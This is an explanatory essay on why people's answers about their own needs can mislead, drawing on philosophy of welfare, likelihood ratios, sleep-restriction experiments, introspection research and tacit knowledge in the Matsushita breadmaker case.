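# Needs people cannot articulate, and the limits of asking as a route to human welfare

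## What a person must do to answer a question about their own needs

Doctors, governments, charities and software makers try to find out what would make people's lives go better, usually by asking them. A patient describes her symptoms, a citizen rates his satisfaction with life, a customer fills in a form. Their answers are self-reports, meaning what people say, when asked, about their own state, wants or reasons. Asking costs little and treats the person as an authority on their own life, and for some things, such as pain, there is little other evidence. Self-reports can also go wrong, and philosophers, doctors and survey researchers have studied how, mostly in separate literatures. A person may not have noticed the thing she needs, may have got used to going without it, may lack words for it, or may prefer to keep it to herself.

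### Needs, wants, preferences and welfare

A retired teacher who is losing her hearing needs a hearing aid, in the sense that her life will go worse without one. She wants other people to stop mumbling. She also has a preference, meaning that she ranks one option above another. She would rather turn up the television than spend an afternoon at a clinic. Her welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well her life is going overall, including the loss of the friends she has slowly stopped meeting in noisy cafés. If someone asks her what she needs, she will probably answer sincerely with the want or the preference.

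Several philosophers define a need as something a person is worse off without. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, takes this idea from Elizabeth Anscombe and Joel Feinberg, for whom a creature needs whatever it cannot flourish without or will be harmed by lacking. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, similarly holds that a person needs a thing when the expected quality of their life depends on it in a certain way. Neither definition mentions wanting, and something can be needed without being wanted, as a tree needs water.

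McLeod concludes that people do not feel their needs. They feel thirst, and infer that they need a drink. The inference is usually right, but a man on a medicine that causes thirst can feel thirsty without needing a drink, and someone with a stomach injury may feel the urge to drink when he should not. A shortage of vitamin D can do harm without causing any feeling that points to vitamin D. Other philosophers had written as though people could feel a need the way they feel a pain, but when McLeod looked for their arguments he found only assertions. If he is right, knowing one's own needs is a kind of diagnosis, and a second person with better background knowledge may do it better. He grants that the speaker is still the better authority in everyday cases, so his argument shows that people can be wrong about their needs, but not how often they are.

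Some philosophers distrust the idea of need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes Brian Barry's objection that "she needs X" is incomplete until someone adds what for, and that any reason to provide X then comes from that purpose. David Wiggins replied that, for the needs people care about, the word already implies the purpose of avoiding harm. The disagreement matters little here, because on either view there is a fact about whether the teacher's life goes worse without the aid, and she may not know it. An example from James Griffin in the same entry raises a harder problem. A group of scholars must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. They need the equipment and only want the extension, yet it would be odd to insist on the equipment when they value the library more. So even proving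 that someone has a need she denies does not settle what anyone should give her.

### Can a person be wrong about their own good?

Whether the teacher can also be wrong about her welfare as a whole, and not just her need for a hearing aid, depends partly on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes.

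Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. They can accept that a person is wrong about her own welfare, even though their theory seems to make her hardest to contradict, since the pleasures and pains are hers. *Do we know how happy we are?* argues that people may be widely and seriously mistaken about their own feelings. Moods are the clearest case, because a mood can colour all of a person's experience without her noticing it. *The experience and meta awareness of pleasure* adds that someone could, at least in principle, be happy and not know it. For a hedonist, these would be mistakes about how a person feels, not about what is worth having.

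Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If only her present wants count, she can hardly be mistaken about them, but they can be a poor guide. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and may now leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, so he stays. He reports his preference accurately, but he might still do better outside. Some desire theorists respond by counting what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. She can easily get this wrong, because she has never had those facts. Even on this theory, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns is making no mistake.

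Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. This view leaves people the most room to be wrong about their own good. It is also the most likely to cause resentment, and critics call it élitist. One reply is to count friendship only when the person also enjoys or desires it. Another is that a theory of welfare doesn't justify interfering, since someone can think a person is badly wrong about her own good and still think the decision is hers.

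Under all of these theories except the crudest version of the desire theory, a person can be wrong about her own good. What she is wrong about depends on the theory, and so does the kind of evidence that could reveal her mistake.

### Six steps from a need to an answer

Suppose a doctor asks the teacher how her hearing is. A lot has to go right for the doctor to get a truthful and useful answer.

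1. There must be something to report. Her hearing has in fact declined.
2. She must notice it. Hearing often fades slowly, and from the inside it can seem that everyone else has begun to mumble. A need that the person has not noticed is an unrecognised need.
3. She must judge what she notices against some standard. "Fine" may mean fine for her age, or fine compared with her late husband. If she has lowered her standard, or trimmed her wants, to fit what was on offer, the result is what philosophers call an adaptive preference.
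4. She must find words. She may know which chair to take at a dinner table, and take it every time, without being able to say what she is avoiding. That is tacit knowledge: knowledge a person can use or show but cannot fully state.
5. She must be willing to speak. If she knows quite well that she is going deaf and denies it because she fears losing her driving licence, that is concealment.
6. The doctor must understand her, and believe her. "I manage" can be a boast or a plea.

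People do not always take these steps in order. A daughter may do the noticing, and a good conversation can supply both the standard and the words. But one failure is enough to spoil the answer, and small risks add up. If each of the five steps after the first went right nine times in ten, and independently, only 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, of real needs would get through. (The independence is generous to nobody in particular; shame, for one, probably makes noticing and speaking harder together.)

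Even a person who completes every step may give an answer that is less useful than the listener hoped. McLeod's example is a recurrent pain in the knee. The sufferer notices the pain, describes it and is glad to talk about it, but she knows only that something is wrong, not whether she needs surgery, exercises or a painkiller.

The psychologist Roger Tourangeau divides the task of answering a survey question into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. His account appears in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*, prepared for a project that brought together cognitive science and survey research. His example is a question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. She may take "two weeks" to mean the current calendar week plus the one before, remember two similar visits as one, or misjudge whether a visit she recalls fell inside the period.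 Finally, she may leave something out to avoid embarrassment, or invent something to avoid disappointing the interviewer.

The two accounts fit together, with some gaps. A patient asked about a visit to the doctor may have forgotten it, but she did take it in at the time. A person with an unrecognised need has nothing in memory to retrieve, so prompting about dates will not help. Tourangeau's judgement step covers estimates and attitudes, so the choice of a standard belongs there. His response step combines finding words with being willing to speak. These are better kept apart here, because a person who cannot find words wants help with them, while a person who is unwilling to speak wants some assurance about what will happen next. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concedes that the cognitive approach had neglected motivational and social sources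 of error.

The survey account is richer on comprehension. Norman Bradburn, one of Tourangeau's co-contributors, studied how people answer when asked how happy they are, all things taken together. Their answers may change if a question about their marriage comes first. Bradburn's explanation is that people then take the general question to cover whatever the marriage question left out. Effortmark's *Book review* of a later book by Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski describes a related experiment, in which people rated both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The two ratings were closer together when the questions were in separate questionnaires than when they were side by side, apparently because adjacent questions seemed to call for different answers. If surrounding questions can change how people understand a word as ordinary as "happy", they can probably change how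 people understand "need" too.

### How much an answer is worth

Suppose the teacher says she manages fine. How much that should reassure the doctor depends as much on how everyone else answers the same question as on whether people in her position tell the truth.

Doctors have a tool for this, the likelihood ratio, which Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, explain for medical tests. Applied to answers, it is

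likelihood ratio = (share of people with the need who give this answer) ÷ (share of people without the need who give it)

An answer with a likelihood ratio above 1 makes the need more probable, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and one with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged. Deeks and Altman count ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. Multiplying the odds of the need before the answer by the answer's likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

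In an invented example, a clinic asks 1,000 older people how well they manage with their hearing, and 200 of them need a hearing aid.

| Answer | Needs an aid | Does not need one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I manage fine" | 160 (80%) | 720 (90%) | 0.89 |
| "I have trouble" | 40 (20%) | 80 (10%) | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | |

Before the doctor asks, the chance that a given person needs an aid is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The answer "I manage fine" multiplies those odds by 0.89, to about 0.22, which lowers the chance by only two percentage points, to 18%. "I have trouble" is more informative because it doubles the odds, raising the chance to 33%.

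Taken at face value, 760 of the 1,000 answers are correct, but a doctor who asked nobody and assumed that everyone was fine would be correct 800 times. "Fine" is weak evidence because most people give that answer, whether or not they need an aid. A different question might work far better. Suppose the clinic asked how often people had to have things repeated last week, and 20% of those who need an aid and 80% of those who do not answered "hardly ever". The ratio for that answer would be 0.25, and the chance that a person who gave it needs an aid would fall to about 6%.

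The same figures give the sensitivity and specificity of the clinic's question, two measures that medical researchers use often. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. If a complaint of trouble counts as a positive result, the question has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 90%. The ratio for a complaint is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and the ratio for "fine" is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

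An answer can be true and still provide no diagnostic information, in which case its likelihood ratio is 1. Deeks and Altman report a study of smoking history and obstructive airway disease, a narrowing of the airways. Among patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked for 40 pack years or more (packs per day times years), compared with 1.4% of patients without it. That gives a ratio of about 20, which would raise a 10% probability of disease to 69%. But 16.9% of patients with the disease and 16.7% of those without it had smoked for between 20 and 40 pack years, so a patient who accurately reports smoking in that range leaves the probability almost unchanged.

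Concealment is especially damaging to the ratio. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of research on misreporting, finds that people commonly edit their answers on embarrassing subjects, and that how much they misreport depends on whether they have anything embarrassing to report. People with something to hide give the same "no" that others give truthfully, so the two groups' answers become more alike. The review also finds that misreporting depends largely on the situation, so the same question can have different ratios in different settings. For example, the answer may be informative when a nurse asks but not when an employer does.

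### The criterion problem

The clinic example takes for granted that somebody has already found out which of the 1,000 people need an aid.

An audiologist can check what people say about their hearing by testing them with tones in a quiet booth. Similarly, Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 1*, judge a liver scan against the correct diagnosis from necropsy, biopsy or surgical inspection. The independent measure used to check a self-report is called the criterion, and without one nobody can say that a self-report has failed. A criterion can mislead even when the question is about plain facts. Survey researchers check what people say about their medical care against official records, but Kent Marquis, in the same volume as Tourangeau's four steps, argues that certain designs for these checks lead to wrong conclusions about both the size and the direction of people's errors.

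No single test can settle how well a person's life is going as a whole. Suppose a man says that his life is going well and a researcher thinks he is mistaken. She might track his moods through the day, find out what he would choose if he knew the alternatives, or look at his health and friendships. Each of these checks fits one of the three theories of welfare but not the other two. The man can always accept her data and reject her standard without being evasive, since he may have the better theory.

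Skidelsky, in *What Can We Learn From Happiness Surveys?*, thinks people probably are reliable judges of their own happiness, but points out that calling them reliable presupposes some other measure of how happy they are. He argues that surveys can refine that earlier measure but cannot replace it. Psychologists usually try to get round this problem through construct validation, which means checking that a questionnaire's results fit background knowledge. Alexandrova and Haybron, in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, find the logic defensible but the practice poor, because researchers run narrow statistical tests and avoid the question of what well-being is. Comparisons between groups have the same problem. *Measurement*, a paper on ageing and self-report, notes that when old and young people give different answers, the gap may reflect a true difference, a difference in how they go about answering,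 or some unknown mixture of the two.

Failure can still be shown, but the case for it is strongest where the need is narrow and the harm is plain, as with hearing, and weakest where the question is whether someone's whole life is going well.

Anyone who wants to replace or supplement asking has to identify the need another way. Observation means inferring a need from signs that someone else can see or record in the person's body, behaviour or surroundings. Modelling means using data to predict what a particular person would feel, choose or say. Empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels (its cognitive part) and being moved by it (its affective part). All three require a criterion for judging whether they are right, just as asking does, and often the only one available is what the person says.

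## Sleep-deprived people who do not notice their impairment

Sleep is useful for studying needs that people fail to notice, because researchers can measure impairment by timing people's reactions instead of relying on what they say. Researchers can also control how much sleep people get, so they can create the need themselves and don't have to guess who has it.

### Two weeks of short nights

In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 35 to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and allowed them no other sleep. For comparison, the other 13 went without sleep for three nights in a separate experiment.

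The participants took a ten-minute attention test, the psychomotor vigilance task, every two hours while awake. They pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared, and a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. In HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose*, Van Dongen explains that half a second can decide whether a driver sees a road signal. He says rested participants had zero or one lapse per test, while those short of sleep had up to 16. The participants also rated their sleepiness, for example on the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, which has seven steps from wide awake to nearly asleep.

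*What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a detailed account of the paper's results by the scheduling company Soon, reports each group separately. After two weeks, the six-hour group had as many lapses as people who had missed one night's sleep, and only the four-hour group reached the level of two missed nights. The paper's summary combines these groups, comparing the effect of six hours or less to that of up to two nights without sleep, and people often repeat the two-night figure as though it applied to six hours. Lapses in the eight-hour group hardly changed, so boredom with the test cannot explain why the other groups got worse.

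The sleepiness ratings rose by only about one step over the two weeks in both the four-hour and six-hour groups, compared with more than two steps over three days without sleep. Most of that rise came early. Soon reports a curvature of 0.24 for the ratings on short nights, where 1 would be a straight line. If that number is an exponent applied to time, the rise after 14 nights is 14 to the power 0.24, or about 1.9 times the rise after the first night. More than half the extra sleepiness people reported over two weeks would then have appeared after a single short night, while their lapses kept increasing almost linearly.

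The participants did say that they were sleepier than before, but their ratings were a poor guide to how much their performance had declined. Ratings in the four-hour and six-hour groups rose at rates that the researchers could not tell apart, although the groups' test results differed. With 13 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Still, an employer who wanted to know which of two workers had been sleeping four hours a night and which six would probably have learned little by asking how sleepy they felt.

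### Why the feeling levels off

After the first short night, a person can easily tell that she feels worse than she did the day before. By the tenth, she has no recent well-rested day to compare with. She may have stopped feeling the extra tiredness, or she may still feel it but judge it against a lower standard, so that "a little sleepy" describes a worse state than it did two weeks earlier. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from her sleepiness ratings alone.

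The participants' brain activity gives some support to the first one. Sleep researchers use slow brain waves during deep sleep as a sign of how strongly the body is pressing for sleep. In the restricted groups these waves responded to the first short nights and then hardly changed. If the feeling of sleepiness depends on the same process, the participants may have described their feelings quite accurately. The feeling would simply have stopped keeping pace with the damage, and a sincere answer would be wrong about the need without being wrong about the feeling. (A doctor who ignored the patient and looked only at her brain waves would have made the same mistake.)

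Van Dongen and his colleagues found that time awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day predicted people's lapses much better. If all time in bed counts as sleep, a person on six-hour nights is awake for 18 hours a day, which is 2.16 hours over the limit and adds up to about 30 excess hours in two weeks. A person who misses one night and stays up until the following evening is awake for about 40 hours, 24 of them over the limit. Four-hour nights add up to about 58 excess hours in two weeks, compared with 48 for two missed nights. These totals roughly fit the test results.

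Long hours awake are probably not the whole explanation, though. Other researchers kept people on 20-hour "days" for 32 days, so those on short sleep were awake for only 15.33 hours at a time. Their lapses still increased fivefold, and again their ratings of their own alertness did not uniformly fall.

A more serious objection is that participants used the Stanford scale to rate how sleepy they felt, not how well they were performing. The conclusion that they were largely unaware of their decline is therefore an inference from their sleepiness ratings. *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* reports an experiment in which participants did judge their own performance. After losing some sleep, they tried harder, did worse, and said that they had done worse. Their sleep loss was milder than two weeks of four-hour nights, and the paper acknowledges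 that people may become less aware of their decline as short nights accumulate. But some of the people in the 2003 experiment might also have admitted to doing badly if someone had asked.

### What other sleep studies have found

Several other experiments show the same early rise in sleepiness. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* reviews a group of them and finds that the first night of four or five hours in bed usually makes people feel clearly sleepier, while further short nights increase sleepiness only modestly. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men's average rating on another scale rose from 3.22 before the short nights to 4.66 after four of them, but only to 4.73 after seven. The review also describes an exception, an experiment with six-hour nights in which sleepiness did not rise after the first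 night but built up strongly from the second.

Sleepiness ratings can still be informative. Zhang and Khatami, in *Heterogeneous daily vigilance responses during supervised in‐lab CBT‐I in insomnia*, followed 56 patients whose treatment limited them to five or six hours of sleep a night for two weeks. Higher sleepiness ratings were associated with poorer attention. But neither measure changed systematically over the two weeks, so the study did not test whether ratings can track a steady decline, which the ratings in the 2003 experiment failed to do.

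Researchers disagree about how the decline itself develops. Belenky and colleagues, in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for a week. Reactions slowed and then seemed to level off at five and seven hours, and got steadily worse only at three. But a week may be too short to show the full pattern. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, the 5-hour and 6.5-hour groups accumulated lapses at almost the same rate in the first week. In the second week, the rate rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level in the 5-hour group and barely changed in the other. Someone on five-hour nights who decided after a week that she was coping would have had no warning of this increase, even from a reaction test.

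People also differ a great deal in how badly short sleep affects them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, concluded that these differences are trait-like, with some people consistently more vulnerable than others. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* reports that, among 15 young men, lapses of attention changed markedly in the more vulnerable but not significantly in the less vulnerable. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured vulnerability by how much each man's lapses had increased.

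A person who says she manages on six hours may be right. The 2003 experiment implies an average need of 8.16 hours a night, but the estimate varied between people with a standard deviation of 3.58 hours, and Soon rightly warns against using the average as a personal target. The participants were few, mostly male, and free of caffeine and work, so their results are not a reliable guide to how a night nurse with two children will do.

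Too little sleep affects more than reaction time. Banks and Dinges (2007), in *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*, list slower working memory and depressed mood among its effects. A person could easily notice either of these and blame something other than lack of sleep.

### Mistakes about reasons

The sleep researchers asked people to rate a feeling. People who are asked what they need usually have to judge causes as well. Someone who says "I need more sleep" is implying that lack of sleep is why the week has gone badly and that more sleep would help.

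Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report the causes of their own judgments and choices. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

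Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by drawing on a general idea of what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Another of their experiments supports this better than the stocking experiment does. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Only some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. These students had not experienced its effect, so they must have been relying on a theory about what moves readers, and the students who had read it were probably doing so too.

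Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who gave another reason could have been partly right. Critics added that some of the experiments by Nisbett and his colleagues used inappropriate statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed one of the experiments, they found evidence that people did have access to their reasons.

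K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied problem-solving by asking people to think aloud, replied that accuracy depends on what people are asked to report. A person can usually report a thought she is having now or had a moment ago, because it is still in her short-term memory. If someone asks her why she did something, she may have no such thought and have to work out an answer as an outsider would. The stockings experiment fits this account well, because the effect of position showed up only in the combined choices of many shoppers, which no single shopper had seen.

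In their reply, Ericsson and Simon successfully defend much self-report, but their defense applies less well to the tired person than to the shopper. A tired person thinking aloud might say that her mind is wandering. During a lapse, however, she fails to respond to something in front of her, and she may have no thought to report.

### Asking how instead of why

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that coaching people to attend to their own thinking might produce better reports. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tried a similar approach in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, using a card trick devised by the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues.

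In the original version, Johansson's team showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he secretly handed them the other one. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps immediately, or 26% if we include people who said afterwards that something had been wrong. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. Johansson's team call this choice blindness.

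Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the trick with 30 students. After two of the three swapped choices, they asked why the student had chosen the face. After the third, they gave the student the photograph face down and interviewed her for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked her to return in memory to the moment of choosing and describe, step by step, where she looked first, what happened next and how she knew she had decided. The interviewer never asked why. If the student began to explain or generalise, the interviewer brought her back to that one choice.

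Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after the long interview and 16 of 48 (33%) after the ordinary question, though the paper's counts vary slightly from page to page. These totals include students who picked out the swapped photograph only after hearing about the trick, and not always with confidence. The gap is just as large if we count only detections made on seeing the photograph or promptly and unmistakably at the end, which were 17 of 25 (68%) and 9 of 48 (19%).

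It is less clear what the interview improved. To notice a swap, a student has to remember which face she chose, but she doesn't need to know why she chose it. The interviewer repeatedly asked students to picture the photographs again, which could have strengthened only their memory of the faces. The study also had no comparison group that talked for half an hour in some other way. The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, though the researchers say they checked the recordings for hints about the faces. Some philosophers doubt that choice blindness shows people misreading their choices. They suggest that a participant who accepts the swapped face may have changed her preference without noticing, and then gives honest reasons for the new one.

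Even on the most cautious reading, patient questions about a particular moment brought back information that a quick "why" did not.

### What to ask a tired person

A tired person may also remember things that a quick question would not bring out, such as when she went to bed on each of the last few nights or whether she had to read the same page twice this morning. A doctor will probably learn more by asking how many hours she has spent in bed over the past two weeks than by asking how sleepy she feels, because time awake predicted lapses and sleepiness mostly did not. The doctor can also ask how a particular task went, as in the experiment where people admitted to doing worse. The time of day when she is asked may also matter. In *Differential Kinetics*, the men's morning ratings of sleepiness rose significantly during the week of short nights, but their evening ratings did not.

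These questions ask about things the person noticed at the time, or could have noticed, so they cannot reveal an impairment she never felt. A record of her hours, whether from a diary or a wearable, cannot show whether short nights affect her badly. Someone has to test her attention, preferably more than once, and compare the results with how she does when rested. A single test in the first week could miss a decline that comes in the second.

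## Bread making and knowledge people can show but not state

A skilled baker may be unable to tell an engineer how he makes his bread, even though he uses that knowledge all day and anyone can taste the result. His knowledge is tacit. This differs from the case of a person who has slept badly for two weeks, who may have nothing to report because she never noticed that her attention was failing. A Japanese appliance maker once tried to build some of a baker's tacit knowledge into a machine.

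### A software developer learns to knead

Nonaka and Takeuchi (1995), in *The Knowledge-Creating Company*, describe how the Matsushita Electric Industrial Company developed the Home Bakery, a machine that turns flour, butter, salt, water and yeast into a finished loaf. Work began in 1984. The project leader's specification called for bread better than the mass-produced kind, from a machine costing 30,000 to 40,000 yen. The first prototype made bread with an overcooked crust and a raw middle.

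Kneading was a large part of the problem. The developers compared X-rays of dough kneaded by a master baker and dough kneaded by the machine, but learned nothing useful. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on the software, then proposed training with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, which was reputed to make the best bread in the city. Her loaves were quite unlike his, even with the same ingredients, and neither of them could explain why. One day she noticed that he was twisting the dough as well as stretching it.

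Tanaka was not a mechanical engineer, so she couldn't turn what she had learned into a specification. She gave her colleagues the phrase "twisting stretch" and told them when the kneading propeller should move faster or more strongly. Her description meant little to people who had never kneaded dough, so several engineers also went to the hotel to knead it. After a year of trial and error, they had added ribs inside the dough case. The ribs stretched the dough by holding it back while the propeller turned. By November 1985 the machine made good bread. A later change, adding the yeast partway through, improved the bread again and removed the need for an expensive cooler. Matsushita launched the machine in 1987 and sold 536,000 in the first year.

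In Nonaka and Takeuchi's interpretation, Tanaka acquired the baker's tacit knowledge through observation, imitation and practice, and she and the engineers made it explicit by turning it into a phrase and a design. Nonaka and Takeuchi write that the finished machine "embodies the skills of a master baker".

The story is good evidence that an apprentice can pick up something a laboratory measurement missed. It is weaker evidence about how much the apprenticeship contributed, since Nonaka and Takeuchi report no comparison with a machine that had all the other improvements but no twist. They also do not say how hard anyone tried to question the baker. The twist was a visible movement with an ordinary name, so an interviewer who asked him to go through one batch of dough moment by moment, as Petitmengin's interviewers did with choices of photographs, might have learned about it in an afternoon.

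### Did the baker's knowledge end up in the machine?

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, think it did not. They made bread with and without a breadmaker and analysed what people had to do in each case.

Their analysis depends on a distinction that the sociologist Harry Collins had drawn with Martin Kusch. As the software-testing consultancy DevelopSense explains, mimeomorphic actions are those that people want to perform the same way every time, such as a golf swing. Polimorphic actions, such as greeting someone, vary with the social situation. A machine can copy a golf swing without understanding golf because the golfer is trying to eliminate variation. A machine that copied one greeting would not be able to adapt it to other social situations.

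Collins and Ribeiro found that the breadmaker copies the movements of only a few of the baker's actions. It replaces some others with a different process, and people do the rest. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a social prosthesis because the people around it make up for what it cannot do, much as the wearer of an artificial leg adjusts to the leg. Unlike a master baker, the breadmaker needs someone to choose the flour, follow the manual and decide whether the loaf is any good.

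Some details in Nonaka and Takeuchi's own account fit this explanation. Owners could buy bread mix that people in a factory had already measured. The engineers struggled with kitchens whose summer temperatures ranged from 5 to 35 degrees, and with different brands of flour and yeast. A baker would presumably adjust to these differences by feel.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the bread is good, but they disagree about whether a good loaf shows that the machine contains a baker's knowledge. One way to test this is to change the conditions. A baker can work out what to do with unfamiliar flour, or how to make a softer loaf for a customer's elderly father, while the machine will continue its programme unless somebody intervenes.

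Collins returned to the baker in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), where he replied to two reviews of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He accepts that a machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable. He also says that building a machine is one way of making knowledge explicit. This seems to concede part of Nonaka and Takeuchi's argument, because the ribs and the propeller could then be an explicit version of some of the baker's knowledge of kneading. In 2007, he and Ribeiro had denied that making tacit knowledge explicit explained the machine's success at all. The later position is easier to defend, because the engineers did learn something from the hotel, although much less than a baker knows.

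The outcome of this argument may not matter to a household that wants fresh bread in the morning. It matters more when the owner of a breadmaker has no one to help him. A widower whose wife did all the cooking may never use his breadmaker, and an engineer who believed that all the skill was in the machine would have trouble seeing why.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Both sides took the idea of tacit knowledge from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known statement, which Nonaka and Takeuchi quote, is that "we can know more than we can tell". In his example, most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand strangers but cannot say how.

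Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people have not stated it. He thinks Polanyi encouraged readers to see some knowledge as mysterious and impossible ever to put into words. Stephen Henry, a doctor and one of Collins's reviewers in the Polanyi Society journal, illustrates the three kinds with medical examples.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the listener doesn't know. Asking can uncover it if the questioner knows what to ask, and if she doesn't, watching can show her. Doctors who use ambient scribes, AI systems that listen to a consultation and write up the notes, run into gaps that one more spoken sentence would fill. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* describes one doctor who tells patients who say "I have a lot of pain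 over here" that the microphone doesn't understand "here". Another repeats the location aloud for the software. A third found that the notes didn't mention a patient's metastatic cancer, which lay behind everything they had discussed, because both of them already knew about it.

Asking is much less useful for somatic tacit knowledge, which is tacit because of what human bodies can and cannot do. In Henry's example, a patient's rash depends on slight changes in her skin temperature and in the antibodies in her blood. She cannot say exactly when the rash started, because she can barely feel the temperature changes and cannot feel the changes in antibodies. Instruments could record both, so observation can reveal what she cannot report. People can also learn a physical skill by practising alongside someone who has it, as Tanaka did, without either of them putting it into words.

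Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in it. One of Henry's patients was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one. She could make that judgement easily, but nobody could write a rule for kindness that would work for every doctor, patient and illness. An interviewer can elicit particular judgements like hers, and an observer can record what the doctor did, although an observer from elsewhere may mistake a respectful silence for coldness. A person probably has to spend a long time among people who make such judgements before being able to judge new cases as she would.

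Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", so he does not rule it out. A machine may still manage some tasks that require such knowledge, even without a written rule. A language model may pick up much of this knowledge from what millions of people have written, even if none of them stated the rule, but it is likely to miss whatever left no trace in the text.

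The three kinds usually occur together and, according to Collins, feel the same to the person who has them. The bread probably involved all of them. Once Tanaka had noticed the twist, anyone could mention it. The baker knew by feel how hard to twist, and what counted as a good loaf depended on the tastes of the people who would eat it. The baker could not have said which was which, so an interviewer whose questions fail cannot conclude that the answer is beyond words, because she may have asked about the wrong thing.

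### Comfortable chairs and good care

People can have the same difficulty with their own needs. Someone trying six chairs can usually tell which is comfortable, but few people could specify the seat depth or back angle beforehand. The choice is good evidence of how the chair feels now but weaker evidence of what the person needs, because a soft chair that feels best for five minutes may hurt their back by the end of the afternoon.

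Good medical care is also hard to put into words, although patients can describe some of it. In *What makes a good general practice consultation?*, a pilot study with people from a low socioeconomic background, patients said they valued clear and thorough explanations. One liked seeing their progress on a weight chart on the doctor's computer. Another was grateful to a doctor who had explained something about 15 times. These patients were describing care they had already received, and someone whose doctor had never shown them a chart might not think to ask for one.

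A recording can help people describe what they would otherwise leave out. Henry and his colleagues filmed ordinary consultations and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Several patients noticed things about how they communicated for the first time. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice to suit the patient, but patients rarely mentioned tone, even though other studies have linked it to how satisfied patients are. A clinic that relied on patients' comments could easily overlook doctors' tone.

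*Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation using video stimulated recall*, a review of research that uses this method, describes a study by Bugge and colleagues in which doctors said what information they typically sought when making certain decisions, but recordings showed that they had not sought it. When they watched themselves, some said they had assumed they knew what the patient preferred, and some said they had been unsure whether the treatment worked. The review concludes that an interview without the video could not have produced these findings. That is convincing for the omissions, which the doctors had not noticed, but less so for the reasons, which they may have worked out afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have done.

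### Watching people at work and asking on the spot

Designers often cannot wait for a recording and an interview afterwards, so some of them observe and ask questions at the same time. In contextual inquiry, a method that Karen Holtzblatt and Hugh Beyer developed for designing software, the designer watches people do their normal tasks at their workplace and asks about the tasks as they do them. She also tells them what she thinks is going on, so that they can correct her. Holtzblatt and Beyer compare the user to a master craftsman and the designer to an apprentice, a role close to Tanaka's at the hotel.

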